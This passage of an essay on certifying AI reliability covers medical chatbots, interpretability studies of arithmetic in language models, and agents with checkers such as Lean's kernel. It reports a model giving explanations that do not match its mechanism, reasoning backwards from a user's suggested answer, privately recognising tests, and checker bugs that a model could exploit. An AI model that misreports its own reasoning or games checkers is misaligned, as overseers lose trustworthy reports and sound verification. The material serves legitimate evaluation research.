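A regulator who adopted this approach would still have to say which conditions are normal for software. Buijsman considers two answers and rejects both.

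One definition is that conditions are normal if they resemble the training data. Buijsman objects that training data may leave out cases that everyone considers normal. Google's system, for example, had learned from high-quality scans, but hurried nurses and dim rooms are normal in a Thai clinic. If those scans defined normal conditions, failing to grade a fifth of the clinics' images would not count against the system.

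The other answer is that the designers' intentions define normal conditions. Those intentions can be too broad, since designers may hope that a system will work for everyone when it works only for some. They can also be too narrow, as GPT-3 suggests. OpenAI's developers probably built this language model as a larger version of its predecessor, but it could do many tasks they had not expected. Buijsman sees no reason why users should be unjustified in relying on it for those tasks if it does them well.

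Approval by intended use handles broad intentions better than narrow ones. If a maker intends its software for all adults, a regulator can demand evidence and narrow the claim to the groups the evidence covers. Regulators do not always insist on this, as with IDx-DR, whose trial included only 12 Asian patients. If the intended use is too narrow, the regulator can only withhold approval for other uses, which doesn't mean the software is unreliable for them. An assessor can therefore choose test cases based on the intended use, but needs the test results to judge whether the software is reliable on them.

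Drug regulators likewise approve a drug for a stated condition and group of patients. The ethicist Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine and machine learning face similar ignorance. Doctors often know that a drug works without knowing how, and they rely on randomised trials instead of theory. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs*, accept the parallel as a source of research strategies, but not as proof that such trials will work for AI. Experience has shown that trials work in medicine, but ignorance of mechanisms does not by itself guarantee that they will work elsewhere.

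One trial assigned 80,033 women to have their mammograms read either by two people or by one person with AI. The two groups had similar rates of cancer detection, and the AI reduced the readers' workload. This is good evidence for using that system in that way. However, a trial of software needs to cover more of the conditions of use than a trial of a drug tablet does. A tablet has the same ingredients in every clinic, whereas the images given to an eye-screening system vary with the camera, the lighting and the nurse.

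### Medical answers from a general chatbot

A general chatbot has no single intended use. People ask the same model to write emails, explain a blood test, suggest a diagnosis or say whether a pain can wait a few days. Under US law, software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. A maker that does not promote its chatbot for such purposes may not need to produce clinical evidence, even if people ask it many medical questions.

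Results can vary between cases even within the narrower task of diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The physicians had reference materials for the very hard cases.

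| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The margin is 14 points smaller on the typical cases, mostly because the physicians did 11 points better on them. The AI accounts for the other 3 points. A hospital deciding whether to use the system needs the margin for patients like its own. If it only wants to know how often the system is wrong, either set gives nearly the same answer, 17% or 20%.

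Neither figure applies to a person typing symptoms into a chatbot. MAI-DxO gathers the information it needs, whereas a member of the public may leave out an important symptom. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes chatbots that identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory. When volunteers used them, the chatbots did worse than a Google search because of how the volunteers phrased their questions.

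An accurate diagnosis can also be the wrong output for the purpose. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, imagine a patient with chest discomfort for whom a model gives these probabilities:

| Cause | Probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux or similar | 52% | 0.1% |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% |
| Acute heart disease | 18% | 15% |
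| Blood clot in the lung | 8% | 10% |
| Torn aorta | 4% | 50% |

Reflux is the most likely cause, and a model that names it would score well on a test of diagnostic accuracy. Patients who have reflux face a risk of 0.1%, but this patient's risk is about 5.6%, the average over all five causes weighted by their probabilities. A chatbot that answers "probably reflux" would be right for 52% of such patients and could send home everyone in danger. If the intended use is to decide who needs urgent care, an assessor has to measure how many dangerous cases and how many harmless ones the chatbot sends to hospital, rather than how often it names the right disease.

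A regulator could approve a chatbot for one use at a time, such as advising adults with chest pain whether to seek emergency care. The maker would have to test it with members of the public asking the questions, and count the conversations in which it gave no clear advice. Approval by use works for a hospital that can restrict a chatbot to the approved use. On an open consumer service, people would still ask about everything else, and an assessor would have to sample their real conversations to find out which uses to test next.

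## Arithmetic in language models: dividing by internal mechanism

A chatbot can use different internal steps to produce two answers that serve the same intended use. If one set of steps is more reliable than another, an assessor may want to divide the answers by mechanism. Researchers have studied these mechanisms closely in simple arithmetic, where answers are easy to check and there can be several ways to reach the same number.

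### Alston's natural kinds

In 1995 the philosopher William Alston proposed that each process token has one natural kind, something like its essence, which is determined by the psychological function at work. The function maps inputs to outputs, such as Smith's view of a tree to his belief that it is a maple. If Alston is right, an assessor discovers the relevant type instead of choosing it, and the day of the week doesn't affect the type because it plays no part in the function.

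Lyons doubts that a token belongs to only one such kind, because several sciences sort the same event into natural kinds and he sees no reason to rank psychology's kinds above the others.

Alston also leaves open how broad a function is. At times he seems to mean the mapping from one input to one belief, so that recognising a maple uses a different function from recognising a cat, or perhaps even an oak. His types would then be about as narrow as Comesaña's, which pair one belief with one body of evidence. Alston gave no way to tell whether two acts of recognition share a function, and Conee and Feldman replied that this brings back the generality problem.

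### Lyons's algorithms and parameters

Lyons divides processes by algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for computing a function. One function can have several algorithms. Someone can multiply two numbers by looking up the answer in a table, by adding one number to itself repeatedly, or by the school method of multiplying digit by digit and adding the rows. Psychologists draw the same distinction between reading a word aloud by recognising it whole and reading it by sounding out its letters.

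Algorithms alone give types that are too broad, since a person may follow the same steps drunk and sober. Lyons therefore adds parameters, which are general psychological variables that systematically affect processing, such as attention, mood or the contrast of an image. His rule is that two process tokens belong to the same type if and only if they share

- the same complete algorithm, and
- the same values of all the parameters.

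The variables that matter depend on the algorithm. With repeated addition, 7 × 12 takes 12 steps and 7 × 98 takes 98, so the size of the multiplier matters. With the school method, the number of digits matters instead, so the two problems can belong to the same type because 12 and 98 both have two digits.

Reliability is not a parameter, because it does not affect the steps. Dim light reduces the information that reaches the brain, which changes the processing and leads to more mistakes. The rate of mistakes is a result of that processing, and nothing in the brain responds to it. The truth of a belief does not affect the steps either, so "yields a true belief" cannot divide a type, and Lyons's rule avoids the collapse that ruined Beebe's rule. A parameter also need not affect reliability. Repeated addition takes longer with larger numbers, but in Lyons's example it is no less accurate. A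 certifier who used Lyons's types would therefore have to merge some that are equally reliable.

Lyons also has to stop people from dividing algorithms at will. Any function is a set of input-output pairs, so someone could split "recognising animals" into "recognising dogs" and "recognising cats" and call these two algorithms. He blocks this with a test based on damage to the mechanism. A function is unitary with respect to a mechanism if the mechanism can compute it and no smaller part of the mechanism could compute any of it alone. If no injury could remove a person's ability to recognise dogs without also removing the ability to recognise cats, the two abilities share an algorithm. He counts a variable as a parameter only if a psychological law describes its effect, which presumably admits image contrast but excludes seeing cows in Cambridge on a Tuesday.

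### Objections to Lyons's theory

Some parameters vary continuously, so perhaps no two tokens have exactly the same values and every type has only one member. Lyons replies that theorists could group the values into ranges, using general rules fixed in advance. He adds that reliability need not mean an actual track record. A coin that someone tosses once and then destroys was not biased just because that toss came up heads. A certifier still needs the ranges, because one result is not enough to measure reliability.

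Another objection is that ordinary people judge beliefs without knowing about algorithms or matching templates. Lyons answers that he is explaining what makes beliefs justified, which may differ from what people think makes them justified. He also suspects that people would use finer categories if they knew more. If they learned that the brain processes colour and shape separately, and believed that one process was much less reliable, they might start to distinguish "seeing colours" from "seeing shapes".

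Two people may also see the same bird, and one may judge only that it is a bird while the other names the species. The less specific belief seems better justified, although the input is the same. Lyons therefore counts general features of the output, such as how specific a category is, among the parameters.

His theory has a more surprising consequence for logic. Suppose people judge an argument by trying for a few tenths of a second to imagine its premises true and its conclusion false, and accept it if they fail. None of these steps depends on the argument's logical form. If the method is reliable overall, someone who uses it to accept an invalid argument is as justified as someone who uses it to accept a valid one. Lyons thinks this is correct, because a good process sometimes gives a wrong result through bad luck.

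The example also shows why a task label does not identify a mechanism. "Addition" names a problem that can be solved in different ways, just as people can solve a deduction problem by applying rules of logic or by imagining situations.

Lyons admits that describing a whole process often requires facts that psychologists don't yet have. Researchers who study language models have better access to their subject, because they can record all of a model's internal activity and switch off any part of it.

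### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, explains that such models learn their own strategies in training rather than being programmed with them, and that their developers do not understand most of these strategies.

The researchers first trained a second network to re-express the model's activity as features, each of which tends to be active for a recognisable kind of input. To learn what a feature does when the model adds, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where the feature was active. They then drew an attribution graph for a single prompt, which shows how features influence one another as the model produces its answer. Anthropic describes this as tracing a "chain of intermediate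 steps" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Finally, they suppressed or replaced features to check that the rest of the model responded as the graph implied.

For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer and ends in a feature for sums near 92. The other handles the last digits. It includes a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table and leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths produce 95.

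When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before. According to the researchers, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add separately. An assessor therefore can't identify the mechanism by asking the model.

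The two methods would fail in different ways. A person who forgets to carry gets 85, ten too low, and can make this mistake only when the last digits add up to at least 10. If the model instead picks the number ending in 5 that is nearest to its rough estimate, an estimate of 92 gives 95, but 89 would give 85 and 101 would give 105. Errors of ten could then go in either direction, and could also occur in a sum such as 31 + 54, which needs no carrying. An assessor who believed the model's explanation might test mostly sums with carrying and miss errors in sums without it.

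The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it helps the model predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes will end at minute 45. In a list of references, it helps the model predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

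Dividing a system by mechanism therefore produces different parts from dividing it by task, because a task can involve two mechanisms and the same mechanism can serve several tasks. If the feature for 6 and 9 were faulty, a profile by task would show some wrong sums and some wrong dates, but not that they shared a cause.

### Many narrow rules instead of one procedure

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic by a general procedure or by memorising answers. They studied four openly available models, mainly Llama3-8B, and concluded that the models do neither.

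To find the parts that matter, they gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one part with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 fell or that of 38 rose, the part mattered. The important parts together form a circuit. The team then replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average and calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

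F = (NL(circuit) − NL(none)) / (NL(model) − NL(none))

NL measures the score the model gives the right answer, relative to the highest score it gives any answer. NL(none) is NL when every part has average activity. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four arithmetic operations, so the circuit alone did nearly as well as the whole model by this measure.

Within the later layers of the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough to do the arithmetic. Most of them follow a narrow rule. For example, one neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a pattern in the inputs, such as an even first number. No single rule singles out an answer such as 158, but several together favour it over the alternatives. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and could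 match 91% of the important neurons to a rule.

The researchers tested the rules by switching neurons off. With all neurons on, the model got about 95% of the test problems right. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 points, more than on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further because other rules still pushed the model toward the right answer. Removing neurons from several of the rules that apply to a problem lowered accuracy much more. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they examined.

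The rules are partly the researchers' construction. They defined the categories by looking at patterns of activity, and assigned a neuron to a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with those the rule covers. Llama3-8B also reads each whole number up to 1,000 as a single unit, and a model that reads digits one at a time might learn a method closer to the one taught in school. Still, the Anthropic study used a different technique on a different model and also found partial methods working in parallel.

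### Choosing a level of description

Buijsman says that Lyons's rule puts all of a system's outputs in one type because the system runs the same algorithm on every input. These results conflict with that reason. If the algorithm is the sequence of matrix operations, he is right about most models. A standard language model multiplies by the same matrices in the same order whether it is adding numbers or writing a sonnet, though mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parts for each piece of text. But if the algorithm is the circuit, a model does not run the same one on every input.

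Lyons's theory supports both answers. He defines a complete algorithm as one that breaks each step down into operations the hardware performs directly. For a language model, these are the multiplications and additions on a chip, which are the same kind of operation for every prompt. By this definition, all the model's outputs belong to one type, whose reliability is the model's aggregate score.

Lyons's test, by contrast, suggests separate algorithms, because researchers can switch off neurons and damage subtraction more in one range of answers than in others. Damage to the chip would affect everything, so the test's result depends on whether the parts of the mechanism are neurons or pieces of hardware.

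Lyons's test is whether one ability can survive without the other, and even at the level of neurons, the result is a matter of degree. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation in Llama3-8B are important for that operation only. Damage could therefore impair addition more than subtraction, but many neurons serve both.

The generality problem thus returns as a choice of level. Claude's answer to 36 + 59 belongs to at least four types:

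| Level of description | Other members of the type |
|---|---|
| Matrix operations | Every output of the model, including sonnets |
| Rough-size and last-digit paths | Probably many other two-digit sums |
| Feature for 6 and 9 | 46 + 29, and the date of the *Polymer* volume |
| Exact pattern of activity | Possibly none |

The top row is too broad and the bottom row may be too narrow, the two faults Feldman described in 1985. Lyons could rely on psychologists to settle how finely to divide human abilities, because they already debate which abilities share a process. Researchers have no comparable consensus about language models.

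Intermediate levels can also produce too many types. There are 501,501 sums of two whole numbers, counting zero, with answers up to 1,000. Suppose an assessor groups them by the last digits of both numbers and by whether the answer falls between 0 and 29, 30 and 59, and so on. That makes 3,400 types with about 150 sums each, but showing by sampling that a type's error rate is below 1% takes about 300 correct answers. The assessor could test every sum instead, but would then know which ones the model gets wrong and would not need the types.

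Researchers also disagree about the units. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams mapped the features of the same model and got different results. A feature that seemed to stand for "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no clear connection to God.

In 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that single neurons are better units than most of the field had believed. *I Can See Everything* (2026) quotes his estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The paper calls the work an important advance but warns against comparing the 90% figure directly with an earlier figure of 1.7%. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), Goodfire also found that removing the weakest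 92% of neuron activations in mixture-of-experts models raised their prediction error by only 2.9%.

If Cammarata is right, different teams could describe a model in the same units. They would still have to decide how many active neurons two answers must share to count as the same type.

### Whether mechanisms predict errors

A certifier can choose a level for practical reasons, picking whichever one best predicts where the model will fail. Mechanisms would then have to predict errors better than task labels such as "subtraction" or "three-digit numbers", which take almost no effort to apply.

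Nikankin and colleagues ran a small test of whether the rules explain errors, using 50 problems that Llama3-8B had answered correctly and 50 that it had got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, the opposite of what we would expect if errors arose because too few rules applied. The team then added up how strongly the neurons favoured the correct answer in each case, and the total was only slightly higher for the problems the model got right.

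Users could not have relied on even a large difference as a warning, because calculating this total requires the correct answer. The test also did not compare the rules with simple labels, such as the operation or the size of the numbers. The faithfulness figure of 0.96 does not help explain errors, because the researchers built and checked the circuit using only problems that the model answers correctly.

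The Anthropic researchers had more success with a prediction about two prompts. Each asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to work through a calculation and suggested an answer. One calculation required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed the model computing it. The other required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot compute unaided, and the graph showed the model working backwards from the suggested answer to a value that would produce it. The researchers predicted that a different suggestion would change the result only in the cosine case, and their experiments confirmed this.

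Dividing by mechanism separated a sound answer from one that depended on the user's hint, whereas a task label such as "evaluating a function" would have put both prompts in one cell. However, anyone could guess that the cosine is harder, so a finer task label might have worked as well. Two prompts are also too few to show how often the method would give a correct warning.

A better test would start with a predictor that uses only what people can see in the question, like the one Zhou and colleagues built from 18 ratings of what each question requires. Researchers could then add information about the mechanism and measure, on new questions, whether the predictor separates right answers from wrong ones more accurately. If it doesn't, a certifier has little reason to do the extra analysis.

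### The limits of current methods

An attribution graph describes only part of a model's computation on a single prompt. Anthropic's graphs do not show why a model attends to one part of a prompt rather than another, and they often do not explain why a feature stayed inactive. In the cosine example, the researchers could see that the model used the hint but not why it did so. A certifier would need to know how often the model uses hints this way across many prompts.

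Fully explaining a model's mechanisms is no longer the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that this has proved difficult and that the team now focuses on safety work that can be useful within 18 months and on describing models at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025, as described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Certifiers therefore cannot expect a full list of a model's mechanisms soon.

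A newer method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe the activity and another to reconstruct it from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain, but training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable.

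These descriptions are coarser than circuits, but they may reveal a difference that matters more to a certifier, between situations the model represents as tests and those it does not. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so in its output. Such tools could therefore help show when a test score does not apply to ordinary use. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses them for some of its monitoring, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

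Reading a model's written reasoning is an easier way to look for its method, but it is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

For now, a certifier can use what researchers learn about mechanisms to choose test cases. For instance, the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a reason to test sums of larger numbers, with and without carrying, because a rough estimate of these sums may be off by more than 5. If the model's accuracy on these sums differs from its accuracy on others, the certifier can report it in a separate cell defined by the size of the numbers. Users can see how large the numbers are before they ask the question, without access to the model's neurons.

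## Agents with tools and proof checkers: assessing the model or the whole system

Some assessments need to cover more than the model. An agent is a model that works in a series of steps, such as searching the web, running code and editing files, and other software or people often check its work before anyone uses it. The user gets the output of this whole system, which can be much more or much less reliable than the model alone.

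### Chains and checkers

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must be right, and the agent gets step i right with probability r_i. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability

R = r_1 × r_2 × … × r_n

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes about 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. These figures come from multiplying the success rates of the steps, r_i. The formula holds even if the steps are not independent, as long as each r_i is the step's success rate when all earlier steps were right. This applies Goldman's conditional reliability to each step. The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and correct their own mistakes.

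The product does not show which step is weak, just as a single mathematics score could not distinguish a model weaker at reasoning from one weaker at arithmetic. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) proves that diagnosing a multi-stage system that finds documents and answers from them takes at least as many independent measures as there are stages.

A checker can make the arrangement more reliable than the model, because the arrangement can hold back the outputs that fail. Let p be the model's success rate, s the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Of all outputs, a share ps is correct and accepted and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted, so

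P(correct | accepted) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a model solves 30% of problems, and the checker accepts 95% of correct solutions and 0.1% of wrong ones. Then 99.8% of accepted solutions are correct, although the model is wrong 70% of the time. The checker accepts only about 29% of attempts, so a certifier also needs to know how often the system gives no answer.

With s still at 95%, the share of accepted outputs that are correct depends on the model and the checker as follows:

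| Model's success rate | Checker accepts 0.1% of wrong outputs | Checker accepts 5% of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.8% | 89.1% |
| 3% | 96.7% | 37.0% |
| 0.1% | 48.7% | 1.9% |

These figures are for one attempt per problem, but many agents keep trying until the checker accepts an answer. If an agent makes 1,000 independent attempts at a problem it cannot solve, the stricter checker has a 63% chance of accepting at least one wrong answer.

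The value of f also depends on which mistakes the model makes. If a model misreads a request and then writes both the program and its tests, the tests may contain the same misreading, and the wrong program may pass. If such misreadings cause a quarter of the wrong programs and all of those pass, f rises from 0.1% to about 25%, and only 62% of accepted programs are correct. An assessor who measured f by planting random bugs would miss this increase.

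### Proofs checked in Lean

Mathematics has the strictest checkers in common use. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel uses basic logical axioms to confirm that a proof has no gaps.

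Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a very large example, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal proof has 2.05 million declarations (definitions, lemmas and so on). If each one had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, the chance that all of them were right would be only 13%. But Lean's kernel checked every logical step, so errors could not accumulate from step to step. In *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, Hartnett describes the same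 advantage for research, where mathematicians can break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and reassemble them with confidence.

The work also tested an older system, in which people write proofs and other people review them. Most of the problems Axiom found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints and missing hypotheses, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the Lean version proves with a different argument.

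Nobody has to trust the agents that wrote the code, but the kernel itself can have faults. In July 2026 Lean fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, even a false one (Lean, 2026). Developers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in two of them. Nanoda, a separate checker, did not have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Even if two checkers rarely share a bug, both may fail against a model that searches for something they will accept.

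The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement expresses the intended claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) mentions looking for added axioms, which the code assumes without proof, and for inconsistent assumptions placed before the theorem, which make any statement provable.

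In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, and described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the Lean code proves a weaker kind of existence, which the official description of the problem accepts only if the proof also establishes further properties, such as a mass gap. Both sides can accept that the proof is correct. They disagree about whether the theorem it proves is the one OpenAI announced, which Lean's kernel can't check.

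Still, people have far less to judge than they would without the kernel. When Anthropic had Claude agents prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, humans wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote and proved all the intermediate statements and checked one another's. A badly worded intermediate statement doesn't harm the conclusion, because the kernel rejects the final proof if the statement doesn't support it. A reader needs to check only the goal, the definitions it uses and any added axioms. Stating Fermat's theorem requires little more than whole numbers and powers, whereas stating the classification of finite simple groups requires definitions of 26 exceptional groups and several infinite families.

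### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Most of the tasks that companies give to agents have no checker as strict as Lean's kernel, so users depend more on how the agent behaves from one run to the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this behaviour with twelve metrics in four groups:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs of a task give the same outcome by similar steps at a similar cost
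- robustness, or whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to be right
- safety, or how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm it does when it breaks them

They use "reliability" for these properties and keep it separate from accuracy. For example, if an agent succeeds in a share p̂_t of its runs at task t, its outcome consistency over T tasks is

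C = (1/T) Σ_t (2p̂_t − 1)²

Two agents can both succeed in 60% of runs but differ in consistency. If agent A always completes three of five tasks and never completes the other two, its consistency is 1. If agent B completes each task in three of five runs, its consistency is 0.04. An agent that always fails also has a consistency of 1, so a certifier cannot use this score without also knowing the agent's accuracy.

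Agent A is better for a user who can avoid the tasks it fails. But if each agent gets five independent attempts at each task, and a perfect checker identifies any correct result, A still completes 60% of tasks while B completes 99%. Models with the same aggregate score can therefore perform very differently as part of a larger system.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time.

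Accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rates better. On GAIA, though, their confidence was no better at separating successes from failures.

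The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide catastrophic harm that an agent does only 1% of the time.

For each benchmark, Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and returns their results. Their figures therefore describe pairs of model and scaffold, and they note that another scaffold could produce different figures. To find out which part caused a failure, an experimenter has to change one part and keep the other fixed.

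### Changing the model or the rules around it

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, ran such experiments in a simulated mining settlement inhabited by software agents. A permanent record, called the ledger, checks each action the agents attempt against the actual state of the simulated world, then accepts or refuses it.

In the first half of the study, the inhabitants were simple programs that stayed the same while the rules for handling evidence changed. Saboteurs cut the supports of a mine at night, and a tribunal later decided who or what had caused the collapse. One rule made each warning sign keep a note of the reading it had replaced. The tribunal could then tell a sudden alarm from an old one and examine the site more closely. Adding this rule changed the verdicts on 107 acts of sabotage:

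| | Correct | Unexplained | Innocent party blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 35 | 28 | 44 |
| With the rule | 75 | 28 | 4 |

The tribunal returned "unexplained" equally often whether it blamed the innocent in 41% of cases or in 4%, so an auditor who tracked only how often the system declined to answer would have seen no difference.

The second half kept the ledger's rules fixed and changed the inhabitants. Marsden and colleagues removed parts of their software, shut them down in the middle of tasks, fed them false reports and replaced all of them with a language model. Five properties held throughout:

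- There was one accepted history.
- The ledger refused every invalid act and gave a reason.
- Inhabitants could recover their duties from the record after a restart.
- The ledger never accepted the same work twice.
- It never accepted a false claim that a duty was complete.

Other properties depended on the inhabitants. When two of them wanted the same resource, the original programs retried about 40 times per run, while the language model stopped trying after one to three refusals. After a false report, inhabitants that trusted its source made about 900 futile attempts per run, while those that distrusted the source made none. The ledger rejected all 5,455 of these attempts, so the report wasted effort but did not corrupt the record.

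Marsden and colleagues respond to the objection that the ledger only did what it was built to do. They argue that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, but still have to test whether they do so under load. This is a fair answer for the refusals, since the ledger faced thousands of invalid attempts. It is weaker for false claims of completion, because all 2,581 of the language model's claims to have finished a duty were true, so the ledger never had a false one to reject. No inhabitant was trying to get around the rules either, and a certifier has most reason to worry about agents that exploit flaws in checkers.

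The tribunal experiments also showed that an extra source of information can make an arrangement worse, depending on what information it carries. When the tribunal could not read the marks left by tools but could consult the inhabitants' beliefs, which contained no eyewitness accounts, it blamed an innocent party in 60 of 102 cases. Without access to those beliefs, it blamed nobody and left all 102 cases unexplained. Adding a truthful witness led the tribunal to name the right culprit in 16 more cases out of 107.

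### What belongs to an arrangement

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) builds a theory around this kind of dependence. A route is a way for facts to shape or correct an output, such as a document search, a measurement, a test run or a human review. An arrangement's route profile records which routes it has for a particular task and which of them can check the others.

Reynolds counts a component as part of an arrangement only if it can still affect whether the arrangement produces, accepts, corrects or withdraws the output during the period under assessment. Without this limit, every chatbot would get credit for all the checking that scientists have ever done. An editor who can block an article before publication is part of the arrangement, but a scientist whose unpublished measurement contradicts the article is not.

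To correct a new error, an arrangement must meet five conditions. It must receive information about the relevant facts, and something in it must detect the mismatch. The check must not repeat the model's mistake. The mismatch must be specific enough to act on, and the output must then improve in time. Reynolds gives the example of a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports when the readings drift. If everyone ignores the alerts, the arrangement meets the first four conditions but still cannot correct itself. A user who corrects a chatbot may likewise improve the rest of that conversation without changing what the chatbot tells anyone else.

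The condition about repeated mistakes concerns f in the checker formula. Reynolds proposes measuring how often the checker errs when the model is wrong, which the checker's overall accuracy does not show. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and two checkers each misjudge 100 of its answers, so both are 90% accurate. The first accepts 100 of the 200 wrong answers and rejects no correct ones, so 89% of the answers it accepts are correct. The second accepts only 20 wrong answers and rejects 80 correct ones, so 97% of the answers it accepts are correct.

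The theory predicts that adding a route helps only with tasks that need it. Reynolds proposes testing this with two kinds of medical question, those about what a guideline recommends and those that depend on a patient's current condition. Searching records should help mainly with the first kind, and a measuring tool with the second. If searching records helped equally with both, that would count against the theory. By the same reasoning, sampling several answers and choosing the most common should make a model more coherent but cannot supply a fact it lacks.

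Reynolds has simulated the analysis but has not yet tested the theory on real systems. A positive result could also simply mean that systems do better when they have the information a task requires. Reynolds therefore sets a harder test, in which the profile must predict results for new combinations of routes and tasks better than a model based only on the information available to each system.

If it passes, route profiles would offer a partial answer to the generality problem. Before seeing any results, an assessor could describe the process as "answering from these records with these checks" instead of "answering medical questions". Reynolds accepts that a careful reliabilist might choose the same description, but the theory would add a reason for choosing it.

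### Where a process begins

Even with a fixed arrangement, an assessor has to decide where the process starts. Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, points out that a single belief can be the end of several processes of different lengths. He compares this to travelling from Michigan to a friend's apartment in New York, where the last step completes both the walk from the subway and the whole trip. Someone who navigates Manhattan well but often misses flights is reliable at completing the walk but unreliable at completing the whole trip.

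An agent's answer can also be the end of several processes of different lengths. Suppose an agent works out which numbers a user wants with 80% reliability, finds them with 90% and adds them up with 99%. The addition alone is 99% reliable, finding and adding the numbers is 89% reliable, and all three steps together are 71% reliable. Weatherson doubts that reliabilists have a principled way to say which length determines whether a belief is justified. A certifier has a principled reason to choose the longest process, because users rely on the system from the moment they make a request. Users therefore need the 71% figure, while developers can use the reliability of the shorter processes to find the weak step.

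Weatherson's hardest case concerns a person who trusts a reliable device without knowing that it is reliable. She believes its reading and concludes that the device was accurate on this occasion. Each step seems reliable, but the whole process checks the device by trusting it. Her conclusion therefore seems justified if we assess the last step and unjustified if we assess the whole process.

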